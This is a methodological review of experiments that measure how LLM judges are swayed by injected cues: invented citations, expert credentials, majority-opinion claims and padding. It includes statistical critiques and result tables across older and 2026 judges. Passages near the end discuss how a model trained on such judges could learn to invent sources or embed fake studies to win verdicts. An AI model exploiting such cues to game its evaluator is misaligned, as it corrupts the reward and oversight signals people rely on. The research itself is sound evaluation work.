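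Marioriyad and colleagues define their verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but the figures they report are net changes, which can be very different from that proportion. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extends the experiment to six judges and has the same mismatch.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers twice, with one answer in each pair labelled as coming from an expert and the other from an "unknown source", and the labels are swapped the second time. The judge picks the answer with the expert label both times in 30 pairs, the answer with the "unknown source" label both times in 12, and the same answer regardless of label in the other 58. Its verdict flips in 42 pairs, but the net shift towards the expert label is 30 − 12 = 18.

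GPT-4o's 62% and 44% are compatible with anything from 18 flips, all towards the expert label, to 94 flips, with 56 towards it and 38 away. If all 18 flips go one way, the label clearly matters. But 94 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 56 to 38 about 8% of the time, so that result could easily be luck. For the invented case, 30 to 12, the figure is about 1%. Readers therefore need the number of flips as well as the net shift to judge how certain the shift is.

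Chance flips tend to cancel in the net shift, so a noisy judge will not look biased on average, but real reactions can cancel too. In the invented case, the 12 flips away from the expert label could be noise, or the judge could be reacting against the label on some questions. Sending the same prompts again would help distinguish the two. If 24 verdicts in 100 change on repetition, chance probably produced about 12 flips in each direction, which leaves 18 towards the expert and none against. If only 2 change, most of the 12 are real reactions. Neither paper includes this repetition; the researchers relied on temperature 0 and a fixed random seed to keep the verdicts stable.

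### Accuracy before and after the cue

If the tester knows which answer is better, the audit can also report accuracy after injection, the share of verdicts that pick the better answer when the cue is present. Ye and colleagues call this "hacked accuracy". It is useful only alongside the accuracy without the cue. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests on the alignment set, the cues lowered average accuracy from 56% to 53% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 80% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was still the more accurate judge with the cues, but its accuracy fell twice as far.

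The comparison also has to use the same items. Without citations, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the better answer for 76% of the whole alignment set but 59% of the 150 questions in the citation tests. Someone who compared its accuracy with citations to the figure for the whole set would blame the citations for a 17-point drop they didn't cause.

Accuracy is another net measure. If a cue turns 15 right verdicts wrong and 15 wrong ones right out of 100 verdicts, accuracy stays the same while the robustness rate falls to 0.70. Accuracy can even rise if the worse answer carries a cue that the judge dislikes. It also depends on the quality of the reference verdicts, and Lukassen and colleagues point out that some of the rejected answers in the alignment set may be as good as the preferred ones. The robustness rate doesn't have this problem because it only compares the judge's verdicts with and without the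 cue.

*Grounded but Not Immune* measures only changes from a correct verdict to a wrong one. Its tool-using judges assessed each item three times without a cue, and the majority verdict became the baseline. They then assessed it three more times with a note from a supposed expert who had reached the opposite conclusion. The harmful flip rate, which is the share of correct baseline verdicts that became wrong when the note was added, reached 40% for one combination of judge and dataset.

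The paper attributes any change to the note, since each verdict is the majority of three runs. That claim is too strong for difficult items. If a judge is right in 80% of single runs, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, so roughly 10% of its correct verdicts would become wrong in a second round even without the note. For a judge that is right in 90% of runs, the figure is about 3%. Effects near 40% are far too large to explain this way, but small effects need to be compared with a second round without the note.

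### Rerunning CALM's tests in 2026

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's twelve tests. They mainly studied typed decision models, but they also sent the same prompts to seven LLM judges. Two of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had been judges in the original study. The other five, all from 2026, were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

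CALM's released data always shows the better answer first, so a judge that prefers the first answer looks accurate. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the answers so that the better one came first in half of the items. They also added three tests. Two add a citation or padding to the better answer, and the third uses the neutral "software engineer" note. Each judge received 13,251 cued prompts once and 972 original prompts twice, for a total of 15,195 requests.

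To check whether an excess could be due to chance, they used a permutation test within items. For example, the judge might see three versions of a question with a citation and one plain repetition. If citations have no effect, any of the four could serve as the repetition. The test picks one of them at random as the repetition, does the same for every item, and recalculates the excess. After 10,000 such shuffles, the p-value is the share in which the excess was at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. The shuffles stay within items because some questions produce unstable verdicts with or without a cue.

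With so many prompts, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. There are 77 combinations of an LLM judge and one of the eleven tests in which a verdict should not change, and 58 of them had a statistically significant excess. (In the twelfth test, the cue ruins the reasoning of the better answer, so a judge should change its verdict, and the excess counts failures to do so.) Lukassen and colleagues therefore count an excess as a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 verdicts in 100. By this rule, 29 of the 77 are biases. Weng and colleagues also chose 5% as the smallest difference that matters in practice, though both thresholds are judgment calls.

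The rule is strict, so a judge that doesn't meet it may still be biased. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, with an interval from 2 to 10. This doesn't count as a bias, but the true effect could be as high as 10, twice the threshold. Inconsistent judges have wider intervals, so they are less likely to be labelled biased.

### Old and new judges compared

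The table shows the average excess per 100 verdicts, calculated from each test's published result, first for all twelve tests and then for the nine from CALM.

| Judge | Consistency, alignment set | Mean excess, twelve tests | Mean excess, CALM's nine | Tests with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 95.9% | 14.0 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.4% | 8.7 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.2% | 11.3 | 10 | 4 |
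| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.4% | 9.3 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 9.7 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.1% | 8.6 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.7% | 9.7 | 8 | 4 |

All five 2026 judges are less biased than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but whether they are less biased than GPT-4o depends on which tests are averaged. Over all twelve tests, the median 2026 judge has an excess of 9.7, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. Over CALM's nine tests, the median 2026 judge has an excess of about 7, compared with 9 for GPT-4o. The added tests make the 2026 judges look worse because these judges strongly penalize the better answer when it contains padding or invented citations.

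The largest improvement is in position bias. Swapping the two answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any 2026 judge. The effects of emotional tone and citations have not weakened. The newer judges are not generally more consistent either, since two of them repeat only about 91% of their verdicts on the alignment set. I would not read a trend into these comparisons, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o cannot represent all the judges of 2024.

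Lukassen and colleagues sensibly reran the old judges instead of copying their results from CALM. GPT-4o had a distraction excess of 13.5 verdicts in 100 in CALM, but only 5 in their tests. They used temperature 0 instead of 0.7, shuffled the answers and placed the pasta sentence after them, and any of these changes could explain the gap. If they had compared new judges in their own setup with GPT-4o's result from CALM, much of the apparent progress would have come from differences in setup.

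### The direction of a shift

The excess counts verdict changes in either direction, so two judges with opposite biases can both have a positive excess. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer with redundant sentences, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance and GPT-4o changed 4. But GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the padded answer 9 percentage points more often than it had chosen the original, while GPT-4o chose it 4 points less often. If these judges supplied the reward in training, GPT-3.5 Turbo would teach a model to pad its answers, and GPT-4o would teach it to avoid padding.

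Sometimes a cue changes verdicts but hardly shifts them in either direction overall. In another test, the worse answer appeared under the name of a strong current model and the better one under the name of an old, weak model. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 10 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, but the share of verdicts for the better-known name rose by only 1 point. The excess alone would wrongly suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo trusts reputation, and the net change alone that it ignores names.

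The direction of verdict changes can also show that a judge is responding sensibly. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts from unsafe to safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict in 141 of 200 cases (70%), always in that direction. That rate would be alarming for an irrelevant cue, but here it shows that the judge responded to the policy.

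### How close the two answers are

The size of a shift also depends on which answer pairs are tested. Ye and colleagues found more bias in the alignment set than in the fact-related set, and suggested that this was because the paired answers in the alignment set are closer in quality. The typed decision models provide more direct evidence because they output a confidence score with each verdict. In a statistical model of all their verdicts, each additional 0.1 of confidence halved the odds that a cue would reverse the verdict.

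A single percentage is hard to apply to other data because it depends on the share of close pairs in the test. Suppose a cue reverses 30% of verdicts on close pairs and 3% on clear ones. With the same judge and cue, a test with 20 close pairs and 80 clear ones will produce about 8 reversals, while a test with 80 close pairs and 20 clear ones will produce about 25. Weng and colleagues selected equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases from a benchmark in which only about 10% are ambiguous, so their pooled figures probably overstate how often verdicts would change across the whole benchmark.

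An LLM judge that answers in text gives no probability, so the tester needs another way to identify close calls. Weng and colleagues called a case ambiguous if its human label depended on whether the standard was strict or lenient. A tester can also run each original prompt several times and see where the verdicts disagree. In Yagubyan's data, an average of 11 runs was enough for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs.

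The tester should then calculate the excess separately for close and clear pairs, because chance affects the two groups differently. Weng and colleagues report that 31% of the flips by their largest judge, GPT-5.6-sol, after a harmless rewording were on clear cases, and they treat these as failures. But the judge changed slightly fewer verdicts after a rewording than on plain repetition, so some or all of these flips may be due to chance. For the four smaller judges, they calculated the excess on clear cases alone, and it was still between about 3 and 7 points.

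How much a reversed close call matters depends on what the verdict is for. Lukassen and colleagues note that close pairs give little information about which of two systems is better, so a ranking may stay the same despite many such reversals. But a reversal can directly affect a filter that keeps or discards single answers, or a reward in training. A cue can also change a reward without changing the verdict, if it shifts the underlying score. In four of the tests, including those for citations, majorities and tone, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts.

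## Authority: invented citations and credentials

An authority cue can make an answer look credible in several ways. Phrases such as "peer-reviewed consensus" make the answer sound like an academic paper. A credential adds a claim of expertise, as when a prompt attributes answer A to a Harvard chemist. A citation points to a source, such as page 142 of a book about birds, which the judge usually can't open.

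A real expert's opinion is some evidence for a claim, but academic phrasing is none. A citation only indicates where evidence might be found, and a judge without a search tool can assess little more than whether the source sounds plausible. Most tests combine academic phrasing, expert opinion and citations in one cue, which is probably one reason their results disagree.

### Citations in CALM

Before CALM, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model judges on answers with fake references. According to a summary by Lukassen and colleagues, the references swayed both groups.

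Ye and colleagues followed that method in CALM. The table gives each judge's robustness rate, its consistency rate on the alignment set, and the resulting excess per 100 verdicts, overall and by citation format.

| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Excess, all formats | Book | Quotation | Web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% | 24.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 | 20.6 |
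| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% | 13.8 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2 | 77.9% | 90.4% | 12.5 | 11.9 | 15.9 | 9.9 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% | 8.8 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The average excess is about 11 verdicts in 100, but it ranges from 1 for GPT-4-Turbo to 24 for ChatGPT.

Web addresses changed the fewest verdicts for every judge. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and familiar to models. Another possible explanation is that most citations in CALM's released file belong to other questions. A misplaced web address adds only a few off-topic words, compared with a full sentence for a misplaced quotation. If the judges were tested on that file, the difference between formats may partly reflect how much off-topic text each one added.

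Ye and colleagues describe authority bias as a tendency to favor answers that cite authorities. In their example, GPT-3.5 Turbo compares two answers about extreme poverty and switches to the worse one once it includes an invented web address. But the excess in the table does not distinguish judges that favored answers with citations from judges that marked them down.

### Do reasoning models resist authority better?

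Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared judges that reason at length before answering with judges that don't. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, which they compared with DeepSeek-V3 from the same family, and R1-70b, which they compared with Llama 3.3, the model it was made from. The fifth judge was GPT-4o.

The judges worked on preference data and factual data. The preference data came from four of the five collections in CALM's alignment set, and the judge had to pick the better of two responses. The factual data were ten-option multiple-choice questions adapted from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The judge had to find the right option, so this test is closer to the hint experiments on reasoning models than to a comparison of two written answers.

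Wang and colleagues always attached the authority statement to a wrong answer. In one sample question, about which element has the symbol Na, a Harvard professor endorses nitrogen. They ran everything three times at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the results.

On the factual questions, the statements lowered accuracy in every subject. Averaged over the four subjects, DeepSeek-R1 lost 11 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 22, which suggests that reasoning helps. But in the other pair, the reasoning model lost more than Llama 3.3, 20 points compared with 14. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost the least, between 6 and 7 points.

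The results by subject are more informative. DeepSeek-R1 lost 3 points in mathematics, where DeepSeek-V3 lost 27, and 13 in chemistry, where DeepSeek-V3 lost 31. In history and psychology the two lost almost the same amount. A model that can calculate the answer has little use for a professor's opinion, but long reasoning is less help with a historical fact that the model doesn't know. (R1-70b does not fit this account, since it lost 19 points in mathematics and only 2 in chemistry.)

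Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that judges defer to authority when they lack confidence. They describe a chemistry question on which DeepSeek-R1 began with the correct answer, then switched to the one backed by authority.

### A gain in accuracy, and whether it is noise

The authority statements did little harm on the preference data. On one collection, Emerton-DPO, average accuracy rose by 8 points even though the statements supported the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may prompt the model to check the claim more thoroughly.

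Before explaining the gain, we should check whether it is real, and the paper's data offer a way to do so. Wang and colleagues tested four biases and measured baseline accuracy, without any cue, separately for each, using the same judges and collections. The spread of those four baselines shows how much average accuracy varies when no cue is involved.

| Data | Accuracy before the authority cue | Accuracy with it | Range of the four baselines |
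|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61% | 47% | 57–61% |
| Chemistry | 55% | 39% | 47–55% |
| History | 68% | 51% | 62–73% |
| Psychology | 77% | 66% | 67–79% |
| Emerton-DPO | 66% | 74% | 66–75% |
| Orca-DPO | 71% | 73% | 71–75% |
| Py-DPO | 75% | 74% | 75–77% |
| Truthy-DPO | 65% | 64% | 63–71% |

Accuracy in mathematics, chemistry and history fell well below the lowest baseline, so those losses are very likely real. In psychology it fell only just below. The gain on Emerton-DPO left accuracy within the range of the baselines. The authority test happened to start from the lowest of the four baselines, and accuracy with the cue was no higher than the 75% that the same judges reached in another test without a cue. GPT-4o is the clearest example, as it rose from 66% to 80%, but its other three baselines were 76%, 78% and 80%.

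Noise may not fully explain the gains, though. GPT-4o's robustness rate on this collection was 0.86, so 14 verdicts in 100 changed, and its accuracy rose by 14 points. All or nearly all of the changes must therefore have been from wrong to right, whereas random changes would go both ways. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, well above all four of its baselines. The size of the average gain is unreliable, but something may have been pushing these judges away from the wrong answer.

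The judges may have been more accurate when the citation was on the wrong answer because they checked claims more carefully, or because they penalized answers with citations. This design cannot distinguish the two explanations, but moving the citation to the better answer can. A judge that checks claims more carefully should then do at least as well as without the citation, while one that penalizes citations should do worse.

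### Citations on the worse and on the better answer

Lukassen and colleagues ran both versions in October 2026, with 150 questions from the alignment set and three newly written citations for each answer. The table gives each judge's accuracy, and the last column gives the average share of verdicts for the answer without the citation. A judge that ignored citations would score exactly 50% there, whatever its accuracy.

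| Judge | Accuracy, no citation | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Verdicts for the uncited answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 59% | 47% | 65% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 62% | 75% | 48% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% | 79.5% |
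| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% | 78.5% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the answer with the citation. GPT-4o already favored the answer without it, and all five 2026 judges did so much more strongly. The eight typed decision models also favored the answer without it. Their median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

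GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 13 points when the worse answer carried the citation, close to the 14-point gain that Wang and colleagues measured on Emerton-DPO. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 14 points when the better answer carried the citation, which more careful checking would not cause. A bias against the answer with the citation explains both results.

The finding could also change the interpretation of CALM's result for GPT-4o. Lukassen and colleagues used the same version of the model as Ye and colleagues and found an excess of similar size: 12 verdicts in 100 with the citation on the worse answer and 14 with it on the better one, compared with 13.8 in CALM. If GPT-4o was also favoring answers without citations in 2024, Ye and colleagues mistook a bias against citations for trust in authority in this judge.

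GPT-6.1 Sol is the most extreme case. It scored 94% with the citation on the worse answer, which would look like excellent judgment without a second test that moved the citation to the better answer.

For the other 2026 judges, the excess is much larger when the citation is on the better answer (26 to 35 verdicts in 100) than when it is on the worse one (9 to 14). The judges don't necessarily dislike citations more on good answers, because a citation on the better answer has more favorable verdicts to change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already rejected the worse answer in 71% of cases, so a citation there could reverse only the remaining 29% of verdicts, and it reversed about two-thirds of them. A citation on the better answer could reverse 71% of verdicts, and it reversed about half of those.

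### What the judges may be objecting to

The results by format give only weak support to the obvious explanation that newer judges recognize invented sources. An unknown author's book called *The Journey of Avian Life* could easily exist, while some of the famous quotations are absurd. If judges marked down only the references they could tell were false, books should have lowered robustness much less than quotations. But with the citation on the better answer, the median robustness rate of the 2026 judges was 0.60 for books, 0.59 for quotations and 0.69 for web addresses.

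The format may show that the books are invented, however. The template ends each citation with a list of topics and a page number, which looks more like a filled-in form than a reference a person would write.

The judges may also penalize an answer simply for including a citation. The alignment set includes requests to write a brief sentence, fix Python code and act out a mugging. A book reference after "The cat jumped on the table" is a small defect even if the book is real. CALM's judge prompt includes relevance as a criterion, so a judge could mark the answer down without considering whether the source exists.

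A penalty for extra text may also contribute. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer with redundant sentences, the 2026 judges changed 10 to 19 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. Adding citations to the better answer changed more verdicts, even though the citations were shorter than the padding. However, the padding test used different questions, with a wider gap in quality between the answers.

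The judges' verdicts also tended to change on the same items. When a citation on the better answer changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it changed another's in 60% of cases, compared with 23% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. This is probably because some answer pairs are close calls for every judge and some citations are strange to every judge. A tester could separate these explanations by attaching several citations of varying plausibility to the same answer and comparing the results for each citation.

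### A benchmark where invented citations win

In the same month, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) published *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, whose results seem to suggest the opposite. Their authority benchmark has 500 items built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Each item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the incorrect answer to include one or two fake citations, invented studies from well-known institutions, and academic jargon, but to leave the claim unchanged.

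One question is what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the incorrect answer is that the phone dies, with a citation to a 2021 paper by Sokolov and others.

The judges had to name the correct answer without any explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78.8% of cases, GPT-OSS-120B in 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%. Gemma 4's accuracy was no better than chance, although the questions mostly concern familiar myths.

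Some of the errors may have other causes. Another item is a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The supposedly wrong answer is that the paper documented a link with vaccination. This fairly describes what the paper, later retracted as fraudulent, reported. The supposedly right answer is that there is no link, which is true but doesn't describe the paper's contents. A judge could choose the first answer because it fits the question better.

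That item also shows a second change, since the correct answer ends with an admission that its author is "not totally sure". Yin and colleagues describe the correct answers in this benchmark as unembellished, but according to their appendix, Llama also degraded them by making them sound casual or hedged. A judge therefore compares a false claim made to look scholarly with a true one that may sound like a guess. An error could come from the citation, the hedging, or both.

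### The missing baseline

Yin and colleagues did not report how often the judges chose correctly between the plain answers, before they were rewritten, so the size of the cue's effect is unknown. If Claude Opus 4.6 picks the right plain answer 99% of the time, the rewriting lowered its accuracy by about 20 points. If it picks the right one 85% of the time, the drop was about 6 points, and most of its errors come from gaps in knowledge.

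Another of their benchmarks is a rough substitute. It also uses TruthfulQA, but the incorrect answers sound certain instead of scholarly. They contain no citations, only phrases such as "It is an indisputable fact", and the correct answers are meant to sound hesitant.

| Judge | Scholarly wrong answers | Confident wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 20.2 points |
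| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2% | 92.4% | 21.2 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 41.8 points |

If the questions in the two sets are about equally hard, then the judges know most of the answers and hesitant wording alone does not mislead them much. The citations and jargon would therefore cause most of the errors. Gemma 4's 51% would mean that the scholarly style overturned a correct verdict on about four questions in ten, not that the model was guessing.

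The comparison is only approximate, because the degree of hedging may differ between the sets. In the printed example of a confident wrong answer, which concerns hair and nails after death, the correct answer is not hedged at all. A proper test would use the same 500 questions in four versions: both answers plain, a citation on the wrong answer only, hedging in the right answer only, and both changes together. Comparing the first two versions would isolate the effect of the citation. A fifth version, with the citation on the correct answer, would show whether the judges trust citations in general or whether these citations just make false claims harder to recognize.

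### Why citations attract some judges and repel others

The two October 2026 studies have no judges in common, so their results could differ because the models do. The tasks also differ in ways that probably matter. In Yin and colleagues' benchmark, the judge decides which of two statements is true, and the invented study is the stated reason for believing one of them. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, the judge compares two finished replies on helpfulness, depth, creativity and other criteria, and the citation is added to the end of one reply.

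Wang and colleagues' results fit this division. Authority statements clearly harmed the judgments of five models on factual questions but did little or no harm to the same models' judgments on preference data. A source is much more relevant to whether a claim is true than to which of two role-play replies is better. Expert labels placed beside an answer are a partial exception, since GPT-4o favored the labeled answer when it compared explanations and similarly tended to favor human authorship in stories.

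The prompts also differ. Lukassen and colleagues' judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so they could note that a reference looked odd and take that into account. Yin and colleagues prohibited explanations but left each model's default reasoning unchanged. Running one judge on both sets of items, with and without an explanation, would show how much the explanation affects the verdicts.

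### Recognizing an invented reference

Yin and colleagues also had each judge review its own verdict for bias. When this review failed, the model typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, yet still concluded that its original verdict was unbiased. This is some evidence that a judge can follow a citation that it would call false if asked.

It is less clear what the model recognizes. The printed example is the Wakefield paper, which is real and notorious, so the model only had to recall the scandal. Nothing about "Sokolov et al." in 2021 shows that the paper does not exist, but a model can still reject it using the fact that phones survive being left on the charger. If judges detect false references mainly by detecting false claims, they will be worst at it when they can't tell whether the claim is true, which is when a reference would matter most.

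In CALM, Ye and colleagues showed judging prompts to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 and asked which bias, if any, each prompt might cause. Both models correctly named authority bias in 84% of the cases where it was present, and GPT-4-Turbo reported no bias in another 14%. This tested whether the models could identify a citation as a possible influence on a judge, not whether they could detect that it was invented. A model that flagged every citation would score even higher. To measure how well models recognize invented citations, a tester would have to mix real and invented references on the same topics and in the same format, then count false alarms as well as correct detections.

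### What a judge would teach another model

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, adding an invented citation raised an answer's share of verdicts by 12 percentage points when the answer was the worse one and by 6 when it was the better one, so training on those verdicts would reward inventing sources. The same citations lowered an answer's share by 14 to 39 points with each of the 2026 judges, so training on their verdicts would discourage invented sources. It might also discourage real ones, because nobody has shown that these judges can distinguish real citations from invented ones.

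The typed decision models' probabilities would give a similar signal. For the median model, adding a citation to an answer lowered that answer's probability by 0.12 when it was the worse answer and by 0.17 when it was the better one.

This does not make it safe to use a 2026 judge as a reward. Lukassen and colleagues tested citations from three fixed templates, whereas a model in training can try thousands of variations and keep the ones that score well. It might learn to mention a study within the claim itself. Yin and colleagues found that, on factual questions, false claims written this way beat casually worded true ones in 21% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge and in 49% with Gemma 4.

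None of these researchers used their judges to train a model, so the consequences for training are inferred from verdicts on fixed texts. Adding human raters might not remove the incentive to invent references, since fake ones also swayed the people in Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues' experiment. A more direct remedy is to look up every reference before the judge sees the answer and remove any that don't exist. The judge would still have to decide whether a real source supports the claim, but inventing a source would no longer improve a model's verdicts during training.

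## Majority opinion: claims that most people prefer an answer

A bandwagon cue usually gives the judge a verdict on the comparison it has to make. If the prompt claims that 90% of people think Assistant B is better, the judge can copy that verdict without reading either answer. A citation or a credential makes an answer look more credible but doesn't give the judge a verdict to copy.

The claim that most people prefer an answer often appears among the judge's instructions, which models learn to follow. A changed verdict can therefore have two causes. The judge may treat the majority's opinion as evidence about the answers, which is conformity. Or it may treat the claim as a hint from the prompt's writer about which verdict to give, which is closer to obedience. Clearly marking which text is an instruction should help against obedience but not against conformity.

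### Telling conformity from obedience

Claiming that fewer than 50% of people prefer B is a more informative control than varying the percentage above 50%. A judge that trusts crowds has reason to choose B at 60% as well as at 90%. If the claim is that 0% of people prefer B, a judge that uses it as evidence should lean towards A, while a judge that reacts to the mere mention of B as better will still choose B.

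Another control is to leave out the majority and include only the statement "Assistant B is better in this question" in the instructions. If this changes as many of the judge's verdicts as the majority claim does, mentioning a majority has no added effect, and obedience to the instructions is the better explanation. A tester can also move the majority claim from the instructions into an answer, where it has no authority over the task. None of the experiments on majority claims described here included the statement without the majority, which is the most direct of these controls, though some used a figure of 0% or a different position.

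### CoBBLEr: 85% of people believe

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced CoBBLEr, a test of six biases in LLM judges. Sixteen models answered 50 questions, half from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and half from a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Each model then chose the more coherent answer from each pair it was shown, with a reference answer provided.

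In the bandwagon test, the prompt included a statement after the two answers that 85% of people believed one system was better. The next line was an instruction to name the better system without explanation, so the judges could not weigh the claim in writing and left no rationales to check.

Koo and colleagues put the score for random choice at 25%. This is consistent with showing the judge each pair twice, with the majority claim favoring a different answer each time, and counting the pairs in which the judge chose the favored answer both times. If the score is calculated this way, a judge that ignores the claim and chooses the same answer both times scores zero.

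Ten of the 16 judges scored above 70%. GPT-4 scored zero. LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Koala also scored low, but they gave a usable verdict in fewer than half of the comparisons, so their scores mean little.

Koo and colleagues repeated the test on eight of the judges with a claim that 0% of people preferred the system. They also ran a distraction test that replaced the claim with an irrelevant fact, such as that the system likes to eat apples and oranges.

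| Judge | 85% prefer it | 0% prefer it | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 86% | 0% | 6% |
| Cohere | 82% | 0% | 14% |
| Baize | 82% | 32% | 24% |
| WizardLM | 76% | 27% | 27% |
| InstructGPT | 85% | 56% | 54% |
| Alpaca | 75% | 52% | 81% |
| Vicuna | 81% | 79% | 78% |

Vicuna was apparently reacting to the system's name. It chose the named system 81% of the time when the sentence said most people preferred it, and almost as often when the sentence said nobody did or stated an irrelevant fact about fruit. ChatGPT and Cohere followed the sentence only when it claimed a majority, which rules out a reaction to the name alone. However, a judge that takes a majority claim as a hint about the desired verdict would produce the same pattern. The last two columns are close for most judges, so the irrelevant fact seems to be a good substitute for the 0% claim.

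Koo and colleagues also gave a version of the test to 75 crowd workers, who followed the claimed majority in 47% of cases. They also followed the irrelevant fact in 35% of cases, so much of their apparent conformity may have been carelessness.

### CALM and the reasoning models

Majority claims swayed Claude 3.5 even though Ye and colleagues let their judges write a short explanation before the verdict. Its robustness rate with a majority claim was 0.610 and its consistency rate was 0.915, so the claim changed about 30 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 5 for invented citations. If the claim and chance act independently, the true effect is about 37 in 100. Ye and colleagues also found that changing the stated percentage between 60% and 90% made little difference. This is compatible with both conformity and obedience, because the majority favors the same answer at every percentage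 in that range.

Wang and colleagues tested the same five judges as in their authority test and always claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer. On Emerton-DPO, one of the four preference collections, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost on each collection.

| Judge | Emerton-DPO | Orca-DPO | Py-DPO | Truthy-DPO |
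|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 56 | 32 | 30 | 28 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 44 | 35 | 12 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | 36 | 30 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 36 | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

In tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 on all four collections of preference data, and R1-70b lost less than Llama 3.3 on three. These results are evidence against their conclusion that reasoning models are no more robust than other models on preference data and tend to be more vulnerable. Reasoning seems to have helped, though not nearly enough, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did better.

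The same kind of claim did little harm to accuracy on factual questions. Average accuracy fell by 4 points in mathematics, by 2 in both history and psychology, and not at all in chemistry. Each of the two reasoning models has identical results for history and psychology, probably because of a copying error, so the mathematics and chemistry results are more reliable. The largest drop for a single judge was 10 points, which occurred with DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics (from 92% to 82%) and GPT-4o in chemistry (from 53% to 43%).

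Robustness rates on these questions were still low, averaging 0.59 in chemistry. Many verdicts changed, but about as many became right as became wrong. Much of this change was probably due to chance, since the questions had ten options and the temperature was 0.7. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the original prompts to measure how often verdicts changed by chance.

Authority statements had the opposite pattern in the same judges. They lowered scores by 11 to 17 points on the factual subjects but by no more than 1 point on any preference collection, while majority claims lowered scores on the preference collections by 17 to 38 points. This is roughly how a judge would behave if it treated each cue as evidence, since a professor is a good guide to chemistry and a crowd is a good guide to what people like. Obedience explains the results less well, because a judge that accepted any verdict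 in its prompt should also have accepted the majority's verdict in chemistry. The two kinds of data also differ in format and difficulty, but authority statements swayed judges on the ten-option questions, so the format alone does not make judges ignore a cue.

### Newer judges

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges with CALM's majority claims on all 439 pairs in the alignment set. They always named the worse answer as the one most people prefer. The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts, the rise in the share of verdicts for the named answer, and the excess when CALM's sentence about an assistant who loves pasta replaced the majority claim.

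| Judge | Excess, majority claim | Rise for the named answer | Excess, pasta sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 15 | 17 points | 4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3 | 0 points | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 1 point | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 8 points | 2 |
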